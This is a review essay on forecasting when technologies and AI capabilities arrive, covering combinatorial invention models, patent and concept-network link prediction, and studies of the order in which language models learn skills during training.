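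This problem is likely to recur, because complex products matter most in a large collection and a small collection can make hardly any of them. In the full kitchen, the average recipe with cayenne has 10.6 ingredients, but the small kitchen could make no cayenne recipe with more than eight. Most forecasts from small collections will therefore be too low, and an occasional one will be much too high because the collection happens to be able to make a complex product. A component's future importance is partly predictable, but a single example doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed.

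### How much this tells us about order

The model of Fink and colleagues implies that if people acquire components in random order, simple products tend to become possible to make before complex ones, because they need fewer components. But the tendency is fairly weak.

Suppose a safety tool needs two components, a dangerous capability needs four others, and someone acquires all six in random order. Whichever technology needs the last component acquired becomes possible second. Four of the six components belong to the dangerous capability, so the tool has a two-thirds chance of becoming possible first.

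A ranking that measured difficulty by the number of components would also put the tool first, so this prediction gives the model no advantage over that baseline.

The random order is also unrealistic, because people look for the components of things they want to build. Fink and colleagues average over random orders, which is reasonable for estimating how useful a component is in general. But random order is a poor assumption for predicting which of two products will be built first when different people want each one.

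### When products become components

Another problem with counting components is that the count depends on what we treat as one component. The satellite navigation system GPS has three components if we count atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. If we break these down into their own parts, it has at least 13, according to *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019). GPS therefore looks like an early arrival by the first count but a late one by the second. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) warns that without a way to divide technology into units, talk of combinations will remain "more a metaphor than a model".

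Fink and Teimouri include this change of units in their model. Once a combination becomes reliable, people can use it as a single component. This makes some products simpler but also adds a component to the pool.

They illustrate this with the ten English words that use only the letters a, b, c and d. Three of these words, including "add", use just a and d. If "ad" becomes a component, those three words need one component instead of two. Someone who draws two components at random can then make an average of about 2.1 words, up from about 1.3. But someone who draws three can make slightly fewer, 4 instead of 4.25, because the pool now has five components instead of four and any particular letter is less likely to be drawn.

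Fink and Teimouri then looked for combinations that would increase the average number of makeable products in three larger datasets. Among combinations of up to five components, 3.4% of letter combinations, 0.015% of ingredient combinations and 44% of drug combinations helped. In all three datasets, about 97% to 99% of the helpful combinations were complete products (whole words, recipes or drug therapies). They take this to confirm that people build new technologies out of finished ones.

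The test favours that result, though. Turning a complete product into a component automatically makes that product easier to make, because it now needs one component instead of several. Turning an unfinished fragment into a component has no such automatic effect. In the drug data, about 1,360 of the helpful combinations are complete therapies, and the whole dataset has only 1,363 therapies, so it looks as if almost any known therapy would pass. The test also doesn't use dates, so it can't show that people made the simpler therapies first and then combined them.

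The model gives a good reason to expect long-range forecasts to fail. People will make next year's technologies partly from today's, and the following year's partly from next year's, so forecasting errors accumulate. If each step of a forecast has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, a three-step forecast will be right only about half the time.

Repeated recombination can also speed up discovery. When Fink and Teimouri turned 20 pairs into components, one after another, the average number of makeable products rose by a factor of between 2 and 28, depending on the data. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) show that if technologies go out of use on a characteristic timescale, this feedback won't eventually make the number of inventions explode, as some people have speculated it will. Their result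 is about the growth of the total, and would be true whichever inventions came first.

### The missing list of workable combinations

All these models need a way to determine which combinations work. Arthur and Polak could check a circuit against a table of correct outputs. Fink and colleagues assumed a "predetermined universal recipe book" and used a dictionary, recipe collections and a website's catalogue of software for their calculations. Nobody has a list like this for technologies that don't exist yet.

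Without a list of the combinations that work, the adjacent possible is too big to be much use. Thirty components have over a billion different subsets. A few may be valuable, but the models can't identify them from the components alone. These models predict what follows once the workable combinations are known.

The cooking forecast partly avoids this problem, since it uses only recipes that the small kitchen can already make. But although it predicts how many recipes will contain cayenne, it can't describe any of the new ones. The AI equivalent would be predicting that many future systems will use a training method without knowing what those systems will be able to do.

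A fixed list may be the wrong idea because, as Arthur points out, new phenomena add components that weren't in the original pool. *Molecular autonomous agents* (Kauffman, 2003) discusses the "non-pre-stateability of the biosphere", the idea that nobody can list in advance all the forms and functions that life might evolve. If technology is like this too, more data on existing products will help with combinations of familiar parts but won't complete the list.

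Specialists can still fill in some of it. An engineer may be able to calculate that two parts will work together before anyone has built the combination. But much of the forecast then comes from the engineer's knowledge, so any success is only partly due to the recombination model.

### Testing the idea on dated inventions

No published study appears to have tested a recombination model on the dates when AI techniques arrived. Such a test would need a dated list of techniques, with the components of each one fixed by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. Fixing the components would be difficult. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which could be counted as two components or divided into a dozen. The list should also include combinations that researchers tried without success, because otherwise a model could score well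 by predicting that every combination will work.

*CHIMERA* (2025) could supply some of the data. It collects cases in which scientists explicitly describe combining ideas as central to their paper, and uses them to train models that suggest new combinations. But a useful suggestion isn't a forecast of what will arrive first, and papers seldom report the combinations that failed. Language models are easier to test because they learn composite skills during training runs that researchers can repeat.

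The closest thing to a dated test covers patents in every field. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which pairs of patent classification codes would appear together for the first time. They trained a language model on patent titles and abstracts, with each patent's codes added as extra words, so it learned the contexts in which inventors use each code. They then scored each pair by how similar the two codes' contexts were.

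For the strictest test, Fenoaltea and colleagues took pairs of codes that had never appeared together before 2024, scored them using patents from 2019 to 2023, and checked the scores against patents from 2024. Because popular codes can end up together by chance, they counted a new pairing as real only if it was much more frequent than the popularity of its codes would explain. A simpler model, in *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024), uses popularity as one of its two predictors, along with similarity of context.

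Their method scored about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A language model about 25 times larger, without the codes as extra words, scored between 0.83 and 0.86. This is good evidence that how inventors write about technologies helps predict which ones they will combine.

It would still be hard to use the method to pick out the next invention, because only one in 20,000 candidate pairings actually occurred. A score of 0.94 means that the average real pairing ranked above 94% of the others. The 7,200 codes form about 26 million possible pairs. If 20 million of those had never appeared together, about 1.2 million would rank above the average real pairing. Many real pairings probably ranked much higher, since a few bad misses can pull down the average, but a forecaster would still have a very long list to check.

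The scores are also a poor guide to timing. On average, pairs that first appeared together in 2023 were already more similar in 2006 than random pairs. Their similarity then rose steadily, which might help to show that a pairing was getting closer. But when Fenoaltea and colleagues scored pairs using patents from 2006 to 2010, the scores predicted pairings in later five-year periods about as well as they predicted pairings in 2011 to 2015. A high score may therefore mean that two technologies will eventually be combined, without showing whether that will take two years or fifteen.

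## Concept networks: forecasting the next topics in AI research

Fenoaltea and colleagues ranked pairs of patent codes, which are fixed categories and often too broad to identify a single AI technique. Research papers allow finer distinctions. A program can extract concepts such as "reinforcement learning" from their titles and abstracts, then link two concepts whenever one paper mentions both. To make a forecast, researchers take the network as it stood on a given date, and a model ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to gain a link within a few years. The highest-ranked pairs are the parts of the adjacent possible that the model predicts researchers will try next.

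### The Science4Cast competition

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built such a network from 143,000 AI and machine-learning papers from 1992 to 2020. It has 64,719 concepts and almost 18 million links. Entrants in Science4Cast, a 2021 forecasting competition, received the network as it stood at the end of 2017, along with a million pairs of concepts that were not yet linked. They had to rank the pairs by how likely each was to gain a link by the end of 2020.

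The score, which Fenoaltea and colleagues also used, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that gained a link above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), who placed fourth with *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, tried some very simple rules. They first added up the links that the two concepts in a pair already had, which measures only popularity. They also counted the neighbours that the two concepts shared, giving more weight to neighbours with few links of their own. Tran and Xie (2021) came second with *Improving random walk rankings with feature selection and imputation*.

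| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | 0.871 |
| Popularity | 0.897 |
| Popularity and shared neighbours | 0.914 |
| The same, weighted by the age of each link (fourth place) | 0.919 |
| Tran and Xie (second place) | 0.927 |
| Best methods | about 0.93 |

The winning entry, Lu's (2022) *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, blended a set of decision trees with a neural network. In a trial on links from 2014 to 2017, the blend scored 0.9031, only slightly better than the 0.9029 for the trees alone. The model relied mostly on the recent popularity of each concept, measured by how many new neighbours it had gained in the previous two years compared with other concepts. The overlap between the two concepts' neighbours also helped.

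Popularity is a simple but strong baseline for network methods to beat. It needs no training, yet it achieves about nine-tenths of the best methods' improvement over guessing. Krenn and colleagues were puzzled that the best scores were above 0.99 for predicting which unlinked pairs would later appear together in at least three papers. Popularity may explain this too, because pairs that quickly appear together in three papers probably consist of very common concepts, which are easy to tell apart from the rest.

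Some of those common concepts aren't research ideas, including "real world" and "experimental result", the fifth and sixth most connected in the network. A forecast that a new method will soon share an abstract with "experimental result" is likely to be correct but isn't useful.

The task also included some hindsight. The list of concepts came from papers up to 2020, so it contained terms that had barely appeared by 2017. Moutinho and colleagues calculated that 33% of the pairs in the competition included a concept with no links at the end of 2017. A real forecaster at that time would not have known to list most of these concepts.

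### A high score and a poor shortlist

Fenoaltea and colleagues' model scored high but still left a very long list to check. To see why, suppose a list contains two true links and 100 false ones, and a model ranks one true link below six false ones and the other below eight. The true links rank above 94% and 92% of the false ones, which average to a score of 0.93, but someone reading down the list finds the first true link in seventh place.

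With 10,000 false links and an equally good model, the true links would still rank above 94% and 92% of the false ones, so the score would still be 0.93. But 600 false links would now rank above the first true one.

| False links in the list | False links above the first true link | False links above the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 800 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,400 | 0.93 |

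In the last row, the model ranks one true link first and the other far too low. This ranking would be much more useful to someone with time to check only ten pairs, but the score is the same.

New links between AI concepts are rare. According to Lu, 3.7 million of 2.09 billion unlinked pairs, or about one in 560, gained a link between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017. Lu's model scored 0.903 for that period, which means the average pair that gained a link ranked below nearly 10% of the pairs that didn't, or about 200 million pairs.

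The same thing happens in materials science. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) tested their models on two million pairs, of which only 307 gained a link between 2020 and 2022. A model with a score of 0.911 flagged 213 of the 307, but also about 121,000 pairs that stayed unlinked. One in 570 flagged pairs gained a link, which is still eleven times better than picking pairs at random. Marwitz and colleagues accept the false alarms because they want to give scientists ideas to consider, but so many would be a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what comes next.

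The model also found mainly the obvious links. Of the 307 new links, 290 joined concepts that already shared a neighbour, and the model found 212 of these. It found only one of the 17 links between more distant concepts, while a version that used the meanings of the concepts found six.

Good shortlists are possible, at least in some fields. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) reports that 72 of its 100 top-ranked pairs gained a link within two years, against 1.75% of pairs overall. True links were about ten times as common there as in Lu's data, although the period was shorter.

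### Forecasting how strong a link will become

A link that rests on one paper may lead to no further research. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, therefore also try to forecast a link's strength, measured by how many papers a year mention both concepts. They reason that breakthroughs come from joining previously separate ideas, so a new link that strengthens quickly may be an early sign of a breakthrough.

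Maillart and colleagues' main network covers quantum computing from 1990 to 2023. Two concepts count as linked only if enough papers in a year mention both, and the minimum rises from two papers in the early 1990s to seven in 2023. One model estimates whether two concepts will be linked one to five years later, and a second estimates how strong the link will be. The first model scores at least 0.95 for every forecast length. The second has a typical error of about 57% one year ahead and 82% five years ahead. The researchers repeated this for robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, training on earlier years and testing on 2022 and 2023, with scores between 0.954 and 0.967.

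These scores are higher than the 0.93 from Science4Cast, but the task was easier. For forecasts five years ahead, the most informative feature was whether the pair was already linked. The test therefore included pairs whose existing link only had to continue, whereas Science4Cast included only pairs that had never been linked. In the main quantum-computing test, the test pairs also came from the same years as the training pairs.

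Although the paper's title refers to breakthroughs, Maillart and colleagues say they forecast only possible precursors. They leave for later the question of whether the predicted links lead to unusually influential work. To check plausibility, they compare two sets of forecasts with the expectations of experts in a 2026 book. The forecasts agree with the experts' expectations, but this doesn't show that either is correct. One of the forecasts is that quantum technologies will grow closer to "generative grammar", a theory from linguistics. Maillart and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence with AI, but it looks more like a labelling error in the database.

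### Forecasting what kind of relation will form

Two concepts can appear in the same abstract because, for example, one method uses the other or the paper just compares them. In *SCoR*, Wang, Sun and Guo (2026) try to forecast how concepts will be related, not just whether they will appear together. They collected 187,848 computer-vision papers from January 2017 to June 2026 and used language models to find four kinds of relation in the full text: one concept uses another, combines with it, replaces it or contradicts it. When experts checked 10,000 of these relations, 93% were valid and 90% had the right direction.

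The forecasts start from 25 June 2025 and cover the following year. Wang and colleagues trained their models on earlier years and used 2024–2025 to choose between versions. Of the about 24.9 billion pairs of concepts with no recorded relation at the cut-off, 47,433 formed one in the next year, or about two in a million.

The final model scored 0.9515. To see what this meant in practice, they had it rank 75 million candidate pairs, selected without using later information, and counted how many of the top pairs actually formed a relation. They did the same for three other models: an earlier version of their own, GraphMixer (a general method for networks that change over time), and a model adapted from Marwitz and colleagues.

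| Model | Score | Correct in top 100 | Correct in top 1,000 | Correct in top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Marwitz and colleagues | 0.898 | 7 | 60 | 297 |
| GraphMixer | 0.929 | 6 | 52 | 409 |
| SCoR, earlier version | 0.944 | 0 | 7 | 76 |
| SCoR, final version | 0.952 | 12 | 90 | 485 |

The earlier version had the second-best score but by far the worst top 100, while the lowest-scoring model had the second-best top 100. Someone choosing a forecasting method by score alone could easily have chosen the wrong one.

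Twelve correct out of 100 is far more than a random ranking would get, which is about 0.02. But the pool contained only 37% of the relations that formed, so the model could not have found the rest. Its 485 correct forecasts were about 1% of all the relations that formed.

The model is less good at predicting which kind of relation will form, with an average score of 0.78. It does worst on relations where one method replaces another or shows that the other fails, the kind that would matter most for spotting a major advance. Only 298 of the 46,466 relations in this part of the test were of that kind, and the final model scored about 0.10 on them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

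### Why a link is not an arrival

All these methods forecast what researchers will write about. A paper that joins two ideas may report that the combination fails, or that it works only on a toy problem. Even a successful paper may come years before a system that works well enough to be useful. In the year Wang and colleagues tested, about 1.07 million pairs of concepts appeared together for the first time, but only 47,433 formed their first relation. So most new links in an ordinary concept network probably don't show that anyone has combined the two ideas.

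Ordinary links also have no direction, so they can't show which of two things had to come first. The "uses" relation in SCoR is the closest to an arrow in a prerequisite network, because it runs from a method to one of its components. But the forecasting test covers only which type of relation will form, not which concept uses which. A method's component may also be replaceable, in which case it is at most a helpful prerequisite.

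Another problem is that a concept can't appear in the network until someone names it. Even when a concept has a name, models forecast less accurately if it wasn't in their training data. *Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts which new pairs of concepts in data-mining and information-retrieval papers will be influential, defined as collecting at least five citations. For papers from one conference, its method scored 0.75 when it trained on pairs from the same years as the test (guessing would score about 0.5). The score fell to 0.64 when it trained on earlier years, which left half the test's concepts out of the training data.

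Relying on popularity can skew comparisons between safety tools and dangerous capabilities. A small research field has few papers and few links, so a model like Lu's will tend to rank its next combinations low. If a safety tool comes from a small field and the danger from a large one, the model will tend to rank the danger higher, even if the tool needs only one more easy step. This bias may be partly realistic, because larger fields try more things, but it doesn't account for how hard the remaining steps are.

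### Would it have flagged the transformer?

The obvious test is to build the network only from papers published before a known advance and see whether the model ranks that advance highly. Nobody seems to have published this test for a named advance in AI.

The transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, appeared in June 2017. Lu's trial run covers that date, since it used the network from the end of 2014 to predict links up to the end of 2017. But its score is an average over millions of pairs of concepts, so it does not show where any particular pair ranked.

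There is also reason to expect the method to miss the transformer. Its designers kept attention, a technique already used in translation systems, and removed the recurrent layers that earlier systems had relied on. Researchers had combined attention with machine translation in 2014, so a network frozen at the end of 2016 would already have linked the two concepts. The model ranks only missing links, so it would not have ranked that pair, and its list has no way to represent the removal of a component, which was the transformer's advance.

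Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering, would have been hard to forecast for a different reason. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The two main concepts behind these models are reinforcement learning and "chain of thought", the usual name for the written steps. The second term became common only in 2022, so a network frozen in 2021 would have lacked it. By the end of 2023 both concepts were popular, and some paper had very probably mentioned them together, which would already have linked them in the network. The pair may have been available to forecast for only a short period, and even then it would have competed with a great many other pairs of popular concepts.

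The closest work to a retrospective test uses language models instead of a network. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on each of 52 machine-learning topics, with monthly cut-offs from July 2024 to June 2025, and asked them to predict five research ideas that would appear next. Another language model then judged whether any paper from roughly the next four months matched.

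Given a summary of recent work, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had one in 95%. This may be partly because the smaller model's ideas were broader, and vague ideas are easier to match. Li and colleagues also warn that some of the later papers may have been in the models' training data. The period covers the spread of reasoning models, but a match on a topic doesn't show that a forecast identified the advance that turned out to matter.

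A fair test would take its concepts only from papers published before the cut-off and would keep later knowledge out of the model. Yoon and colleagues kept later knowledge out by showing the concept names only to a language model whose training data ended before the test period. With a 2016 cut-off, this precaution would rule out every modern language model, because all of them were trained on text about the transformer.

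## Training runs: the order in which language models acquire skills

Language models allow a more direct test than patents or papers, because researchers can build a task from parts they choose and check whether a model learns the parts before the whole. During a training run, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model practises predicting text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and researchers can test each one. A task's emergence time is the point in the run when the model first passes a set accuracy on it.

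Prerequisite links are also more trustworthy if someone designed the tasks around them. In *CurLL*, by contrast, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw the links between more than 1,300 skills taken from school curricula. Some links run backwards in time, including one from an English skill to a science skill that children learn a year earlier.

### The most useful skills first

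A model could learn skills in a regular order even if none of them depended on another. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn many separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Under this proposal, the more predictions a skill helps with, the earlier a model learns it.

Suppose we rank the skills from most to least used. In the proposed model, the share of predictions that need skill number k is proportional to

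k^−(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, skill k takes k^(α + 1) times as long as the first. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill takes about 25 times as long as the first and the hundredth about 630 times as long. Each skill appears suddenly, but the average error over all predictions falls smoothly, because it combines a great many small jumps.

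Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit string is odd or even, and some puzzles come up much more often than others. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency.

No puzzle was a prerequisite for any other, but the order in which they were learned was still fairly regular. So if several language models learn tasks in the same order, it may only be because they were all trained on similar text, in which the same skills are common.

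Researchers still disagree about what sets the order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists frequency, prerequisites and "domino" effects among the explanations. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the domino model with the one based on frequency. Its formulas imply that the tenth skill would take about ten times as long as the first under the domino model, and 25 times as long under the frequency model. Theories that predict the same order of skills can therefore predict very different timing.

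### When one skill helps with another

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a prerequisite by experiment. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of A and B needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. Half of the mixture is data for A, so A has to help quite a lot to make up for the lost practice at B.

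Chen and colleagues' main example is a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives five statements in scrambled order, such as "r is 1", "y is the opposite of r" and "b is the opposite of y", and asks for the value of one letter. Finding y requires working out r first, and finding b requires working out both. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on questions about the third letter in the chain. When they mixed in equal numbers of questions about the first and second letters, the model reached the same low error in 35.9% fewer training steps. Because only a third of the mixture was about the third letter, the model needed about a fifth as many of those questions as when it trained on them alone.

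This prerequisite is helpful but not strict, since the model also learned the third letter from questions about that letter alone. Under this definition, two skills can be prerequisites of each other, which a prerequisite network doesn't allow.

The experiments also showed an unexpected link between skills in three-digit addition. The model learned to predict the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens. People work in the other direction, starting with the ones column and carrying into the tens.

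The number of arrows depends heavily on what counts as a skill. When Chen and colleagues treated the task categories in one dataset as skills, they found 42.7% of the possible arrows. They found 3.9% in a collection of legal texts divided by source, and 97.4% in a set of instructions divided by type. The last two networks would be nearly useless for predicting order, because almost no skills are connected in the legal network and almost every skill helps every other in the instruction network.

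A helpful prerequisite can still determine whether a particular model learns a skill. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* found that models too small to learn sums from examples of sums alone could learn them after first training on two other operations, maximum and median. A larger model could have learned sums without that earlier training.

Teaching the easier steps first can help too. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems of increasing length. The model did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks than a copy that started with the longest problems and used the same amount of computing. But according to *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), attempts to impose an order on training have had mixed results. One possible reason is that ordinary text already mixes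 easy and hard material, so a model can learn the easier steps first without an imposed order.

### Tasks with known parts

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such an order in ordinary training runs. They wrote 53 simple tasks, including copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. They then chained simple tasks together into 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with changing lower case to upper case.

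In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues tested ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The four Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, usually 80%.

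The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about who a pronoun refers to. They next learned to change between upper and lower case, then to produce plurals and "-ing" forms, and then to translate. They learned the harder reasoning tasks and many of the composite tasks last or not at all.

### Did the parts come first?

Of 76 composite cases, 54 emerged no earlier than their components. Another 19 emerged before one component, and 3 emerged before both.

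If a composite and its two components came in random order with no ties, the composite would be last a third of the time, so we would expect about 25 cases of each kind. The real results are clearly better. But Liu and colleagues never say what the 76 cases are. They list only 38 composites, but their stated plan to check every combination of composite, component and model would give several hundred cases. Some of their other comparisons use up to 107 tasks, more than the 91 they describe, so the 76 may include composites missing from the list.

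The test is also lenient because it counts ties as successes, and ties are likely when checkpoints are far apart. Liu and colleagues put the gap between checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. If a model learned to write "RUNNING" 15 billion tokens before it learned to write "running", both skills could easily show up at the same checkpoint, and the case would pass.

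The other source of easy successes is tasks that a model never learns. Twelve of the 38 listed composites require the model to spell its answer backwards, and their scores usually stayed at zero. When comparing models, Liu and colleagues gave last place to tasks that never emerged. If they did the same here, each of these composites passed automatically.

A composite is also likely to come last for a simple arithmetic reason. If a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, and its mistakes on them are independent, it will get both right only about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Both components have then passed the 80% threshold, but the composite won't pass until the model gets each component right about 89% of the time. A forecaster who just ranked the tasks by difficulty would predict the same order, and Liu and colleagues don't compare their network with such a ranking.

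The 22 exceptions are therefore more informative than the 54 successes. All three composites that preceded both components involved finding a first letter. In the simple version of this task, the model sees a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree" and must answer "t". In the composites it sees a single word, which may well be easier. Similarly, the simple upper-case task uses single letters, while producing "RUNNING" requires capitalizing a whole word. So the simple tasks aren't exactly the steps that a composite requires. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, and that a model may solve a composite in some other way. The problem of alternative routes thus arises again, even though the researchers specified every dependency themselves.

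### How far models agree

Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the orders in which tasks emerged in each pair of models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the 45 pairs, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Ignoring ties, 0.81 means very roughly that two randomly chosen tasks will emerge in the same order in both models four times out of five.

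That is impressive for models that different organisations trained on different mixtures of text. Size seems to matter at least as much as model family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlated at 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size, but at only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

Some of the agreement comes from tasks that neither model learned, because these all tie for last place. To see how much this can matter, suppose two models are tested on ten tasks. They learn five of them in exactly opposite orders and never learn the other five:

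| Task | Place in model 1 | Place in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 1 |
| F to J | Tied for last | Tied for last |

Two models can learn tasks in opposite orders and still have a rank correlation of 0.72, because the same five other tasks are too hard for both. The real figures are unlikely to be this misleading, but Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation for learned tasks alone.

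A smaller study comes closer to doing so. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused the same set of tasks, 130 by their count, on four models with 254 million parameters each. Three of the models first trained on artificial data, such as logical proofs or sorting exercises. All four then trained on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The correlations between the orders in which pairs of models learned the tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. Each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, apparently those that both models learned, and there was one run per model. So some agreement probably remains without the ties, but there are too few tasks and runs to estimate how much.

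The same study shows that timing can change while the order stays similar. The model that began with logical proofs needed 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text to reach an average of 80% on 17 of the tasks than the model with no such start. But the orders in which the two models learned the tasks correlated at 0.80. Someone who knew the order from one run could have made decent guesses about the order in the other, but would have been badly wrong about when each task would emerge.

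### What counts as emerging

The agreement depends on how the threshold is set. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine of the models with four definitions of emergence. Two definitions set the threshold at a fixed accuracy, and two set it at a fraction of the model's best score on the task.

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
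| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Agreement is much lower with the relative thresholds, but it doesn't disappear. A correlation of 0.5 means that about two-thirds of task pairs come in the same order, compared with half by guessing.

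Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative thresholds make weak models look as if they have learned tasks they can't really do. Suppose a strong model's best score on an arithmetic task is 90% and a weak model's is 4%. The strong model has to reach 45% to count as halfway to its best, which may take hundreds of billions of tokens. The weak model only has to reach 2%, which it could do by luck at the first checkpoint. Arithmetic would then look like one of the weak model's earliest skills. This explanation fits the figures for the Pythia models, which have more similar abilities. The three in this comparison still correlated with each other at between 0.75 and 0.87 with the half-of-best threshold.

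But the fall also suggests that much of the agreement under fixed thresholds reflects which tasks are hard. A fixed threshold puts a task late in the order if models improve at it slowly, and last if they never get good at it. Dividing by the best score removes some of the information about difficulty, and the models then agree much less.

A fixed threshold is still the right choice for predicting arrivals, because a capability has to meet a stated standard. With a threshold of half its own maximum, a system could qualify as able to find software flaws even if that maximum were very low. However, the choice of fixed threshold can change which skill emerges first. If accuracy on one task climbs early and stalls at 70%, while accuracy on another climbs later to 95%, the first task emerges first at a threshold of 50% but never emerges at 80%.

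Luck also matters when a test is short. Some of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions, and passing 80% means getting at least 10 right. A model guessing at random would do that about 2% of the time. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about a third, and emergence time depends on the first pass. Requiring a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints mostly prevents this. The average correlation under that rule was still 0.79, so lucky passes can't explain much of the agreement.

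### Filling in a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite task's whole learning curve, meaning the model's accuracy on the task at each point in the run. They used the model's internal representation of each task, which they calculated by averaging the model's internal activity just before it answered examples of the task. Tasks with similar representations tended to have similar learning curves.

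To predict the curve for one composite, they left out its scores and combined the scores of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar representations. As a simplified example, suppose the method gives one similar task a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4. If those tasks score 20% and 50% after 200 billion tokens, the predicted score at that point is 32%. The weights stay the same throughout the run.

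The predicted curves matched the real ones fairly well. The average R² for each of nine models was between 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 means the two curves rise and fall perfectly together. In one model, R² was 0.99 for translating a French word into English capitals but 0.51 for translating an English word into French capitals.

The method fills in a missing curve using the other tasks' scores from the same point in training, so it isn't a forecast. Predicting the composite's accuracy at 200 billion tokens requires a model that has already trained on 200 billion tokens.

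Liu and colleagues also used one fixed set of representations for each model and don't state which checkpoint it came from. But they kept only examples that the model answered correctly, including examples of the composite task they were predicting. So they needed a model that could already do that task at least some of the time, which a forecaster waiting for the capability to arrive doesn't have.

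The method also relies on comparisons with other composites. When Liu and colleagues predicted from the simple tasks alone, accuracy got worse for every model, and the average error rose from about 10 percentage points to 24. R² fell for seven of the nine models but rose slightly for the other two. It can rise even when the error grows because R² here measures only the shape of the curve, so a prediction that is always 20 points too high can still score a perfect 1.

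This is discouraging for attempts to predict a new capability's arrival from its components. The simple tasks include the parts of each composite, and the researchers knew exactly when the model had learned them. Their predictions were still much better when they also used tasks closely related to the composite, such as the same translation in lower case. Learning to combine the parts seems to take additional time that can't be inferred from when the parts were learned.

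A real forecast would use only the scores and representations available up to a chosen checkpoint to predict which tasks will emerge next. The saved checkpoints would make this easy enough to try.

### What changes when training starts again

A model starts training with random numbers, and a different set can change what it learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random numbers. In one test, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models learned this, but others of the same size never did. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, though at different times, and larger models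 learned it faster on average.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what the models were missing. A transformer predicts the next token by drawing on particular earlier tokens, and its attention pattern shows which ones. The researchers took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and put them into the checkpoint before it, which couldn't. The earlier model could then do most of the task. The number test needed at least two patterns together, one for looking at the previous token and one for copying.

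When the researchers supplied the missing part, the capability appeared, so its absence had been holding the capability back. This is much better evidence of a dependency than the order of two dates. But the part may be a strict prerequisite only for transformers. On one artificial task, a network that combines tokens in a different way learned the right pattern about ten times better than a transformer.

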